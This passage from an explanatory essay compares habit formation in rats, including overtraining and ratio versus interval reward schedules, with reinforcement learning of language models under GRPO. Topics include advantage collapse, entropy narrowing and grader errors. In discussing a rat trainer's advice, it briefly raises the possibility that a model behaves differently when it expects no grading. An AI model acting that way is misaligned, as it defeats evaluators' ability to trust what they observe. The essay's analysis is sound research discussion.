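where S is the proportion of slips and R the proportion of other errors. The index is positive when people slip towards the well-practised orange rules more than towards the newer blue ones. Between half a second and one second after the arm appeared, it was 0.17 higher in the group with 600 trials, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Between two and a half and three seconds, the gap was only 0.016. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), which reports two experiments with this kind of design, argues that tiredness or generally weaker control cannot explain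 the pattern, because either should have affected late responses as well as early ones.

The result is less clear when the parts of the index are examined separately. Most of the early difference came from the orange trials, where people with more practice slipped less often towards the blue rules. Their extra slips towards the orange rules on blue trials, which most people would call acting from habit, were too few to distinguish from chance. Oh and Collins also excluded almost half of the 143 eligible participants for inattention or for strategies such as alternating between two keys, which left 37 people in one group and 36 in the other. Their experiment is good evidence that practice made the old rules easier to use quickly, but weaker evidence that it made people misapply them.

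Quick, fluent action is a poor sign of habit. Garr and Delamater trained rats for 60 days, and the extra practice made them more accurate and, in some respects, more consistent, but they still responded to devaluation. *Two facets of automaticity* reports that people whose trained movements had become more automatic, judged by speed and consistent timing, showed less habitual responding after devaluation. The team found the same relation in a second study, whose analysis they had fixed in advance.

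### What practice does by itself

Practice makes a response faster to prepare, and a person who has to act within about half a second will often give the practised response even when it is no longer correct. Given more time, people usually adjust, and rats often do too, even after very long training. Adams's rats and several later groups of rodents did stop adjusting, so extended practice probably contributes to habit under some conditions. But 500 rewards were enough in his experiment, while rats that could earn up to 3,000 in another still adjusted when the reward was devalued. The number of repetitions therefore does not reliably predict habit unless the reward schedule, the other actions available and the time the animal or person has to choose are also known.

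## Are AI models overtrained in the sense that rats are?

Adams's longer-trained rats earned 500 pellets by pressing one lever in one box. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Overtraining is practice that continues well after the learner has mastered an action, so these totals are hard to compare. Whether a model is overtrained depends on how often it repeats the same task and on what training does once the model nearly always succeeds.

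### Repetition in published training runs

Developers spread a model's attempts over many tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training for 1.6 passes over the data, which works out to about 208,000 questions with 26 attempts at each. By comparison, even the rats that Adams trained for less time earned 100 pellets.

Training runs from 2026 look similar. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA on two open models, describes several specialist models whose skills NVIDIA later combined in one. NVIDIA stopped training the reasoning specialist before it had seen all of its 25,600 tasks once, while an image-reasoning specialist went through its first set of tasks almost twice. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a research run on a public set of mathematics problems, 17,391 of them distinct according to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026).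 At the other extreme, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single problem.

| Training run | Tasks | Attempts at a task per update | Updates | Total attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 208,000 | 16 | 10,400 | about 26 |
| NVIDIA reasoning specialist | 25,600 | 16 | 80 | 16, for tasks it reached |
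| NVIDIA image-reasoning specialist, first stage | 16,090 | 16 | 114 | about 29 |
| Research run on mathematics problems | 17,391 | 8 | 460 | about 27 |
| Single-problem experiment | 1 | 1,024 | about 2,000 | about 2 million |

Counting repetitions by task can understate how much practice a model gets, though. Reading the error message first helps with thousands of different bugs, so a model may repeat that step in most of its attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw small models learn a general strategy of this kind in a puzzle game, trying another tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the probability of switching tools at a certain obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the other tool there during reinforcement learning. A strategy may therefore be repeated millions of times even if each task is repeated 26 times.

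### Practice beyond mastery

Under GRPO, a group teaches the model nothing if all its attempts pass or all fail. If a model passes a task with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p^G is the chance that all of them pass and (1 − p)^G is the chance that all of them fail. As p approaches 1, mixed groups become rare. The push behind each success shrinks too, since the average advantage of a passing attempt is (1 − p)(G − 1)/G.

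| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 8 teaches anything | Chance for a group of 16 | Average advantage of a passing attempt, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.438 |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 0.175 |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 0.044 |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 0.009 |

A success at a task the model passes 99% of the time thus reinforces the behavior about a fiftieth as much as a success at a task it passes 50% of the time. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a defect, because the grader's feedback is valid and the update doesn't use it. But it is also a safeguard against habits. Under Thorndike's law of effect, every reward strengthens the response, with no such reduction as success becomes routine.

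The same arithmetic applies to a step within an attempt. Suppose all eight attempts at a bug begin by reading the error message and only three pass. The eight advantages still add up to zero, so the updates towards and away from reading the message cancel. Training stops strengthening a strategy once the model always uses it, even on tasks the model often fails.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the advantages but not the pattern. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a passing attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. One pass among seven failures gets 2.65, while each of seven passes beside one failure gets 0.38. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), as accuracy rises, most advantages shrink towards zero and the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative ones. Late practice therefore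 mainly pushes the model away from occasional mistakes.

Practice can still have an effect after mastery when the reward is more than pass or fail. NVIDIA cut its video specialist's reward by up to 5% for correct answers with long reasoning. If four of eight correct answers earn 1 and the other four earn 0.95, the mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. The model is then trained strongly to be brief on a task it has already mastered. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent to do research on the web, left out the division, so small differences in reward stayed small.

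Some training rules also include terms that don't depend on reward. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), these can dominate the update when rewards within a group barely differ. DeepSeek penalised the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, which slows change in general. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used no such terms and discarded groups with identical rewards, so a group in which every attempt earned full reward had no effect on the weights.

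Wang and colleagues came closest to training a model the way a rat is trained in a box, by having it repeatedly attempt a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Each update used 1,024 attempts. The model's accuracy on this problem levelled off before the hundredth update, yet its average score on other mathematics tests rose by 3.4 points between updates 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 updates, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its reasoning on the test problems stayed readable.

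An odd response that appears only in one heavily practised situation looks like a habit, but Wang and colleagues did not change the value of the answer to see whether the response persisted. Their training also included a bonus for varied output, which applies even when every attempt passes and may have helped produce the gibberish.

### Dropping tasks that are too easy

Attempts at mastered tasks use computing time and teach a model little, so developers remove those tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA tested the starting model on every task, discarded those it passed every time, and moved from easier to harder tasks as training went on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) kept only problems that the starting model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. *VeriGraph* (2026), which describes a data analysis agent, used a narrower range of pass rates, from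 10% to 80%.

Pass rates change during training, so some developers keep checking them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes remeasuring task difficulty whenever the accuracy of a model specialized in command-line work stopped rising. Other developers repeat tasks on purpose, but only while the model still struggles with them. In *Prompt replay* (2026), a task could come back up to 15 times while its pass rate was between 25% and 75%. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes storing tasks for more practice if fewer than 25% of attempts were correct, and retiring them once 50% were.

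Adams, by contrast, kept his longer-trained rats pressing a lever that they had long since mastered. Even without a strict filter, models may stay far from mastery. In the run on mathematics problems, training accuracy rose from 7% to about 50% and stayed there from roughly update 150 to update 460. That average may include some problems that the model always solves, but those would give zero advantage.

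### Training that keeps strengthening successes

Developers also use methods that can keep changing a model after it passes almost every time. In supervised training on passing attempts, they train the model to reproduce stored successes token by token, as in pretraining. Each attempt counts fully, however often the model already succeeds. In one version of the experiment in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, the training set contained 39,623 correct attempts. The number for each problem matched the number of successes during reinforcement learning, so the problems the model solved most often supplied the most examples. The push towards a stored attempt fades only as the model becomes nearly certain to reproduce it, whereas in GRPO the push fades as the model becomes nearly certain to pass.

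Most of the published recipes include a supervised stage, though it often uses attempts by a stronger model. NVIDIA found that Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving over several passes through the same demonstrations, so supervised training may repeat the same examples more than reinforcement learning does.

A different scoring rule would also remove the brake. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes an advantage of +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, whatever the rest of the group did. This mainly helps the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. But when every attempt passes, the update now pushes up the probability of all eight. If the attempts are fresh samples from the current model, these pushes cancel on average, for the same reason that GRPO can subtract the group mean. Within a single group, though, the sampled solutions become more likely and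 equally good ones that were not sampled become less likely. Over a long run, a model could drift towards a few of its own solutions by chance.

### Attempts become more alike

Something like this narrowing occurs under GRPO, well before mastery. Researchers measure it by policy entropy, the average over tokens of −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is choosing evenly between two tokens. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. The model samples its likely actions most often, so successful attempts raise the probability of those actions the most, and the model then samples the alternatives even less.

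In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy during reinforcement learning in a model with 7 billion weights. Entropy fell further on problems like those in training than on other kinds, and generally fell further when the training problems were fewer and more alike. It ended at 0.118 with one update per batch of attempts and at 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised rewards in training but raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than one percentage point, and they lowered the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 74.4% to 71.3%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that this kind of training mostly reinforces success on problems the model could already solve and can reduce the number it can solve at all.

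The closest parallel to overtraining in these training runs is that a model's responses become less varied with repetition, mostly in familiar situations. But entropy measures how much a model varies its response to the same text, whereas a habit is a response that doesn't change when the value of its result changes. A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may give a different one when the prompt states a new scoring rule. Garr and Delamater's rats also became more consistent with practice and still responded to devaluation. Researchers even found that reward-seeking increased during one training run, and an action that follows the model's beliefs about its reward is not a habit.

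Tang and colleagues consider it healthy for entropy to fall as a model grows confident in behaviour that works, and speak of collapse only when entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising. When their agent collapsed, it repeated a narrow set of research behaviours. A single near-certain choice early in a search can determine which sources the agent sees, so slightly less variety per token can mean far less variety between whole attempts. The team resumed training from a checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its level before training, and accuracy on a mathematics competition ended up higher than without the bonus, so skill can improve without the narrowing.

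### Losing the ability to learn

Long training could also make a network slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports this in models of 5 million to 314 million weights that were trained on a series of languages and then on Vietnamese text. Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, but size alone seems unlikely to prevent the loss. These models were tiny by current standards and learned by predicting text, without rewards. NVIDIA reports a related problem in large models, which can gain less from reinforcement learning after very long supervised training.

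Practice with rewards may have the opposite effect. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, gave pairs of identical copies of a model the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. The copies had already learned the rewarded answer and gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 plays of a simple game. When every copy then had to learn a new version of the game, the copy whose answers had affected its rewards improved faster than the other in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as slowly as those whose answers had not affected their rewards. Practising a mastered answer therefore seems to have helped later learning, at least in a model with 0.6 billion weights and over only 64 updates.

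### A rat trainer's advice

Some animal trainers overtrain on purpose. In the post *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice writes that to make an animal's behaviour last without rewards, a trainer must "overtrain and gradually wean off rewards". A dog, for example, should learn to sit in different places, for different people, and with and without a biscuit in sight. The neuroscientist suggests that AI developers similarly train good behaviour in varied settings, sometimes with reinforcement and sometimes without.

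In animals, this advice partly guards against the gradual loss of unrewarded behaviour, which does not happen in a model with fixed weights. A model might still behave differently when it expects no grading, and varied training could help with that. But GRPO offers no obvious way to withdraw rewards gradually. An attempt without a score produces no update, and giving a good attempt a score of zero would push the model away from good behaviour. GRPO also does not overtrain readily, because its updates shrink as the model masters a task, so overtraining a model would probably require supervised training as well.

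The post reports no experiments on models. If the method produced a habit, the behaviour would persist without reward, as it did in Adams's overtrained rats, but it would also persist when it did harm.

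## Why do interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules?

Experiments on habit differ in the amount of practice and in the rule that decides which presses earn food. Under a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many responses the animal has made. On a random ratio 20 schedule, every press has a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet, so a rat gets one pellet for every 20 presses on average, however fast it presses. Under an interval schedule, the reward also depends on how much time has passed. On a random interval 60-second schedule, a pellet has a 1 in 60 chance of becoming available each second, and it then stays available until the next press. Presses made before a pellet is available earn nothing. Similarly, checking a letterbox more often does not bring more letters.

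### Ratio and interval training compared

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, some on a ratio schedule and others on an interval schedule, and then made the sugar unattractive by pairing it with illness. In an extinction test, devaluing the sugar reduced lever pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats.

DeRusso and colleagues (2010) reported, in *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement*, that rats on interval schedules became habitual sooner than rats on ratio schedules even when the two schedules gave comparable rates of reward. The amount of food the rats earned therefore probably does not explain the difference. However, matching the rate of reward leaves the groups different in another way. Rats press faster on ratio schedules, so if both groups get the same number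 of pellets per minute, the interval rats get more pellets per press.

Gremel and Costa (2013) controlled for differences between animals by training the same mice on both schedules. Each mouse pressed a lever for the same food in two distinguishable settings, one with a ratio schedule and the other with an interval schedule. After eating their fill of that food, the mice reduced their pressing more in the ratio setting, a difference that a failed devaluation cannot explain.

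Not every comparison has found that interval schedules produce habits sooner. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained mice for a week to press for sugar water. With commonly used settings, mice on a ratio schedule earned 0.12 rewards a minute and mice on an interval schedule earned 0.67, so an experiment with these settings varies the rate of reward as well as the schedule. The team then lowered the ratios so that both groups made about the same number of presses per reward.

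Each mouse took two extinction tests on separate days, one after filling up on sugar water and one after filling up on ordinary food. The mice pressed less in the second test than in the first, regardless of which food came first, and the size of the drop did not depend on the training schedule. Half the mice took the tests in each order, so this decline should not have hidden a large effect of devaluation. The result suggests that a week on an interval schedule does not reliably make mice more habitual than a week on a matched ratio schedule.

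### Dickinson's explanation

Dickinson proposed that goal-directed control depends on the correlation an animal experiences between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward. On a ratio schedule, faster pressing brings more food, which helps the animal learn that pressing produces food. On an interval schedule, faster pressing brings hardly any more food.

Psychologists call a formula that relates the two rates a feedback function. For interval schedules, DeRusso and colleagues use one that William Baum published in 1973:

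r = 1 / (t + 0.5/B)

Here r is the number of rewards per minute, t is the average scheduled interval in minutes, and B is the number of presses per minute. The term 0.5/B is the average time between a pellet becoming available and the next press. If presses are evenly spaced, they are 1/B minutes apart, and a pellet becomes available on average halfway between two of them. For a random ratio 20 schedule, the function is r = B/20.

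| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, random ratio 20 | Rewards per minute, random interval 60 s | Rewards per minute, random interval 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 3.64 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 3.81 |

A rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its food on the ratio schedule but gains less than 3% on the 60-second interval schedule. On the interval schedule, pressing faster raises the reward rate substantially only when the rat presses very slowly. For example, going from one press every two minutes to one press a minute would raise it from 0.5 to 0.67 rewards a minute.

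The animal cannot see these averages directly, because pellets arrive one at a time and partly by chance. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) describes how a recent version of Dickinson's theory deals with this. The model divides the animal's recent memory into stretches of time, counts the presses and rewards in each, and computes the correlation between the two counts. If a rat alternates between minutes with 10 presses and minutes with 20, the correlation between presses and pellets per minute would be about 0.28 on the random ratio 20 schedule. On the 60-second interval schedule, it would be about 0.01, too small for a rat to notice.

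The correlation also depends on how the animal behaves. A rat that always presses 15 times a minute never finds out what pressing faster would do, on either schedule. The theory can therefore explain the effects of overtraining, because practised animals tend to press at a steadier rate.

Perez and Dickinson, in *A theory of actions and habits*, add a second system, in which each reward that closely follows a press strengthens a habit. The strengths of the two systems add up to the total tendency to press. On this theory, habit accounts for more of the pressing on an interval schedule because goal-directed control is weaker, even if the habit itself is no stronger than on a ratio schedule.

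### Does the correlation make the difference?

*Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* reports that people responded more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, whether the schedules were matched on the probability of reward per response or on the number of rewards per minute. Two kinds of interval schedule with different reward probabilities, but the same weak correlation between response rate and reward rate, produced similar response rates. This suggests that people are sensitive to the correlation. But the study compared response rates, which can be high even when the response is a habit.

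Another reason animals press more slowly on interval schedules may be that these schedules reward pauses. On a random interval 60-second schedule, a press has about a 1.7% chance of earning a pellet if it comes one second after the previous press, and about a 15% chance if it comes ten seconds after. On a random ratio 20 schedule, the chance is 5% either way. Pérez and colleagues tested this explanation with 36 rats. Some were on an interval schedule that adjusted the probability of reward to the rat's recent rate of pressing, so that a single long pause brought almost no advantage. These rats pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule with a similar rate of reward, and faster than rats on an ordinary interval schedule.

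The same experiment raises a more direct problem for Dickinson's theory, because the correlations that the rats experienced were similar on the different schedules and approached zero as training went on. Perhaps in the first few sessions, while their pressing still varies, rats learn what pressing produces and remember it. That would explain how rats on ratio schedules stay goal-directed after the correlation has faded, but not why goal-directed control seemed to grow with long ratio training in the 2021 experiment by Garr and colleagues.

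Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, trained rats on random interval schedules that gave some a strong correlation between pressing and reward and others a weak one. In the first experiment, both groups pressed less after devaluation. In the second, which used schedules with fewer rewards, neither group did. Reward density affected whether the rats were goal-directed, but the correlation had no detectable effect. This is the strongest evidence against the theory because the experimenters deliberately varied the correlation that is supposed to matter.

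Evidence from people suggests the opposite. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed had students play an investment game. Each press of the space bar invested one unit of a made-up country's currency, and some presses returned 40 units. Students visited two countries in turn. They then learned that one country's currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value, and they kept playing without seeing any returns.

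Devaluation reduced responding on ratio schedules but had little effect on interval schedules, except when the intervals were short. Two later experiments varied the strength of the relationship between responses and rewards, and trained some students beforehand to respond at a variable rate and others at a steady one. Devaluation affected responding only when the relationship was strong and the students' responding varied enough for them to experience it, which are the two conditions Dickinson's theory requires.

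The game is a weaker test of habit than it seems, however. Each press cost one unit of the currency that had collapsed, so pressing in that country became almost free as well as almost worthless. The two countries never appeared together, so a student who kept pressing in the collapsed economy gave up no earnings in the other. Students may therefore have kept pressing out of indifference rather than habit. Indifference alone, though, would not explain why pressing dropped after some training conditions but not others.

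### Starting to press and continuing to press

Reed also offers a different explanation. Rats and people tend to respond in bouts, which are runs of quick responses separated by pauses. Reed proposes that the response that starts a bout is a habit triggered by the situation, and that the responses that continue it are goal-directed. How often bouts start depends on the overall rate of reward, not the type of schedule. Ratio schedules produce more responses within each bout, so a larger share of the responding is goal-directed and devaluation reduces it more.

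Reed separated the two kinds of response by counting a press as the start of a new bout if it came more than a second after the previous one. In the experiments where devaluation had an effect, it reduced only the presses within bouts, which fits the proposal. If the proposal is right, both kinds of response are present on every schedule, and "ratio training keeps behaviour goal-directed" would mean that ratio training changes the mixture of the two.

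Balleine and Dezfouli favour chunking, which implies instead that devaluation should mostly affect whether a sequence starts. Garr and Delamater trained rats to perform a sequence, and the rats' behaviour fitted that prediction after 20 days of training but not after 60.

Reed's proposal has little support from animal data so far. Thrailkill's analysis, as summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, found that measures of bouts did not distinguish goal-directed from habitual responses, although the overall response rate after devaluation did. Reed's one-second cut-off may also work better for human key presses than for other behaviour. Separating the start of a bout from its continuation is an interesting way to analyse response rates, but it does not yet explain the difference between schedules.

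### The time between the press and the food

DeRusso and colleagues tested whether the timing of rewards could be the cause. They gave three groups of mice interval schedules that all averaged 60 seconds and differed only in how predictable the interval was. A pellet became available exactly every 60 seconds for one group, with 50% probability every 30 seconds for another, and with 10% probability every 6 seconds for the third. The feedback function is nearly the same for all three, so Dickinson's theory doesn't obviously predict a difference between them.

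After two days on these schedules, every group pressed less after filling up on the pellets. After four more days, the mice with fixed intervals still did, but those with random intervals did not. The team did not report directly testing whether the effect of devaluation differed between the groups then, so this result is only suggestive. A contingency test gave clearer evidence. Pellets now arrived every 20 seconds without pressing, and each press delayed the next one. Mice with fixed intervals cut their pressing significantly more than mice with the most random intervals.

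Mice on fixed intervals learn roughly when food is due. They pause after each pellet and press faster as the interval runs out, so most of their presses come shortly before food. Mice on random intervals can't predict the food this way, and they press at a steadier rate. DeRusso and colleagues found that the time from each press to the next pellet was much shorter on the fixed schedule. They suggest that this closeness in time between press and reward, which psychologists call contiguity, keeps pressing goal-directed.

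They also computed a correlation between pressing and reward and found no difference between the groups. But they used time slices of a fifth of a second, so the correlation mainly measured whether presses and pellets coincided. It did not directly measure whether periods of faster pressing bring more food, which is what Dickinson's theory is about.

Garr and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats. Goal-directed responding was stronger and appeared sooner on fixed intervals than on random intervals. Studies from two laboratories, in two species, therefore support the advantage of fixed intervals.

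However, habits do not require unpredictable rewards. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that quickly became insensitive to devaluation although every fifth press earned sugar water. The lever entered the box at the start of each trial, which may have strongly triggered pressing. Ten other rats on the same schedule had a lever that was always present, and they were still sensitive to devaluation after 43 sessions. A ratio schedule can therefore produce apparent habits if a clear signal marks each opportunity to respond.

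Delaying the reward tests contiguity more directly, because it lengthens the gap between the press and the food without changing the feedback function. If each pellet on a ratio schedule arrives 20 seconds late, pressing twice as fast still brings twice as much food. *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation* (Urcelay and Jonkman, 2019) found that rats became insensitive to devaluation more readily with delayed rewards than with immediate ones. *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions* (Perez and Urcelay, 2025) then reported that delays also weaken goal-directed control in people.

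Dickinson's theory can accommodate this effect of delay if the animal compares its pressing and its food over short stretches of time. If the stretches last 10 seconds, a pellet that arrives 20 seconds late falls in a later stretch than the press that earned it, which weakens the correlation between pressing and food. If they last several minutes, the delay would hardly matter. Without an independent estimate of their length, the theory can fit almost any effect of delay after the fact.

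Contiguity does not easily explain the original difference between ratio and interval schedules. On a random interval 60-second schedule, a rat that presses steadily waits about a minute on average between a press and its next pellet, because a pellet is equally likely to become available at any moment. A rat that makes 20 presses a minute on a random ratio 20 schedule also waits about a minute on average, but only the rat on the ratio schedule can shorten the wait by pressing faster. Delay and randomness explain differences among interval schedules better than they explain why ratio schedules protect goal-directed control.

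### Rich and lean interval schedules

Rewards come closer together on a richer interval schedule, so both theories predict more goal-directed control there. Garr and colleagues found this after moderate training, when rats on a random interval 15-second schedule responded to devaluation and rats on a 45-second schedule did not. But with extensive training, the rats on the 45-second schedule also became goal-directed, whereas the usual account is that overtraining produces habits.

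Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, found a different pattern after 15 training sessions. Their rats pressed two levers that appeared in turn and earned different foods, an arrangement that may itself protect goal-directed control. One group earned food at intervals averaging 15 seconds, and the other at intervals that lengthened to 90 seconds. In the extinction test, the 90-second group pressed less on the lever for the food paired with illness, but the 15-second group did not.

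The rich group had also earned about 1,400 rewards, compared with about 470 in the lean group. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues therefore reversed these totals by giving the rich group short sessions and the lean group long ones. This time both groups responded to devaluation, so neither showed a habit. Across the two experiments, habit appeared only in rats that had earned many rewards at a high rate.

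In a third experiment, every rat had one rich lever and one lean lever, and both earned the same pellets. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing more on the rich lever, but the rats still pressed it more than the lean one. If the drop reflects goal-directed control and the remaining presses reflect habit, both were stronger on the rich lever. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards make both develop faster.

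This would reconcile their results with those of Garr and colleagues. Rats on a rich schedule would learn what pressing produces early and develop a strong habit later. Rats on a lean schedule would be slow to do either, so they might look habitual after moderate training because they had not yet learned enough about the outcome. But the explanation does not specify how fast each process grows, so it could fit many patterns of results. To test it, experimenters would need to devalue the reward at several points in training on each schedule, using different animals for each test.

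### Two ways to ignore the value of a reward

The experiments suggest that animals on interval schedules can ignore devaluation for two different reasons. The mice of DeRusso and colleagues adjusted to devaluation after two days of training, but those on random intervals no longer did after six. They had known what pressing produced and had probably since formed a habit. The lean-schedule rats of Garr and colleagues ignored devaluation at first and adjusted only after long training. At first they had probably not connected the press with the food strongly enough, much like the rats in the earlier overtraining experiments that ignored devaluation after two sessions.

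Most comparisons of ratio and interval schedules have used a single test after moderate training, which cannot distinguish these causes. Ratio schedules may keep animals goal-directed partly because more presses bring more food, which makes it easy for an animal to learn that pressing produces food as long as its pressing varies. Delays, random timing and sparse rewards make the connection harder to learn. The correlation between pressing and reward is probably one of several influences on that learning, but Garr and colleagues found no effect of it, so it is unlikely to be the main one under interval schedules. Comparisons of these schedules with the training of AI models therefore need to consider when the reward arrives and how clearly it depends on the action, as well as whether it depends on the number of actions or the time elapsed.

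## Is an AI model's reward closer to a ratio or an interval schedule?

A rat's schedule relates its presses per minute to its pellets per minute. A model in training has no response rate of this kind. The software draws a fixed number of attempts at each task, and the clock plays no part in the reward that *DeepSeek-R1* describes. What can change is how often the model takes an action, measured as the share of its attempts that include it. The counterpart of the feedback function, which relates a rat's rate of pressing to its rate of reward, is therefore a curve relating this share to the average reward per attempt:

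R = s₀ + q(s₁ − s₀)

Here q is the share of attempts that use some approach, s₁ is the average reward of attempts that use it, and s₀ is the average reward of attempts that don't. The slope, s₁ − s₀, is how much the average reward would rise if the model went from never using the approach to always using it. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the slope equals ΔP, the measure of contingency.

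A pass-or-fail reward resembles a ratio schedule. If only one approach repairs a certain bug, and it always works, a model that finds it on 20% of attempts averages a reward of 0.2 per attempt, and a model that finds it on 40% averages 0.4. The grader scores each attempt separately, so a success doesn't make the next success less likely to be rewarded, whereas a rat on an interval schedule usually has to wait after collecting a pellet before it can earn another.

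Within a single attempt, the reward from repeating an action can level off. Running the tests after changing the program is useful, but running them four more times without changing anything doesn't increase the reward.

The comparison between pass-or-fail training and ratio schedules is an inference from how graders compute rewards. It does not establish that pass-or-fail training keeps a model goal-directed, as ratio training seems to do for rats.

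### A worked example

Real rewards often include other parts, and graders make mistakes. In the table, the bug and the approach stay the same and only the scoring rule changes.

| Scoring rule | Average reward, approach used on 20% of attempts | Average reward, approach used on 40% | Increase | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a working program | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% | 1 |
| The same, but the grader rejects 46% of working programs | 0.11 | 0.22 | 100% | 0.54 |
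| 1 point for a working program and 1 for correct format, which every attempt earns | 1.20 | 1.40 | 17% | 1 |
| 1 point for a working program, but the grader also accepts half of the broken ones | 0.60 | 0.70 | 17% | 0.5 |
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

In the third and fourth rows, doubling the use of the approach raises the reward by only 17%, which looks more like an interval schedule. But a policy-gradient update pushes the model towards an approach, on average, in proportion to the slope, and the format point does not change the slope. If three of eight attempts pass, the format point changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. The mean rises from 0.375 to 1.375, but the advantages are still +0.625 and −0.375. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves that its analysis of pass-or-fail rewards also holds for any added bonus that settles at a constant.

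Under Thorndike's law of effect, a reward that comes regardless of what the animal does would strengthen whatever it was doing at the time. GRPO subtracts such a reward, so it strengthens nothing. The lenient grader in the fourth row does more harm because it halves the slope.

The strict grader in the second row is realistic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) compared four widely used programs that check answers in reinforcement learning. On identical inputs, the share of known correct answers accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the programs. If a checker rejected correct answers at random, the reward would stay proportional to success, as on a ratio schedule that requires more presses per pellet. In practice, checkers reject correct answers written in particular ways, so part of the reward depends on notation.

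### Bonuses for format and length

DeepSeek gave the format reward and the accuracy reward equal weight. Format rewards are easy to earn. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports that, in a run that trained a model to reason about places, the share of correctly formatted answers quickly rose to nearly its maximum, while the accuracy reward kept rising until near the end of training.

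Until every attempt earns the bonus, missing it can offset the main reward. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that a correct attempt can receive a negative advantage when the reward has several parts. Suppose that six of eight attempts earn both of DeepSeek's points, one has the right answer without the markers, and one has the markers with a wrong answer. The last two each earn 1 point against a mean of 1.75. Both therefore have an advantage of −0.75, and the update discourages the right answer as much as the wrong one.

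Developers have found ways to tie bonuses more closely to success. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes giving them only when the answer is right. In the example, the wrong answer would then receive no reward and fall to −1.625, while the right answer without markers would have −0.625. Developers can also withdraw the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several copies of itself. Moonshot rewarded the task result and added bonuses for genuine speed-ups and for copies that finished their work, then reduced the weight of both bonuses to zero during training.

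### Scores with a ceiling

Scores that stop rising are a closer match for the flat part of an interval schedule's curve. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes two rewards for writing code. One is the share of tests that the code passes, and the other is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten tests, fixing one more fault might earn 0.1 under the first rule and usually nothing under the second. Under both, the reward stops rising once every test passes, so checking for faults that the tests can't detect adds no reward.

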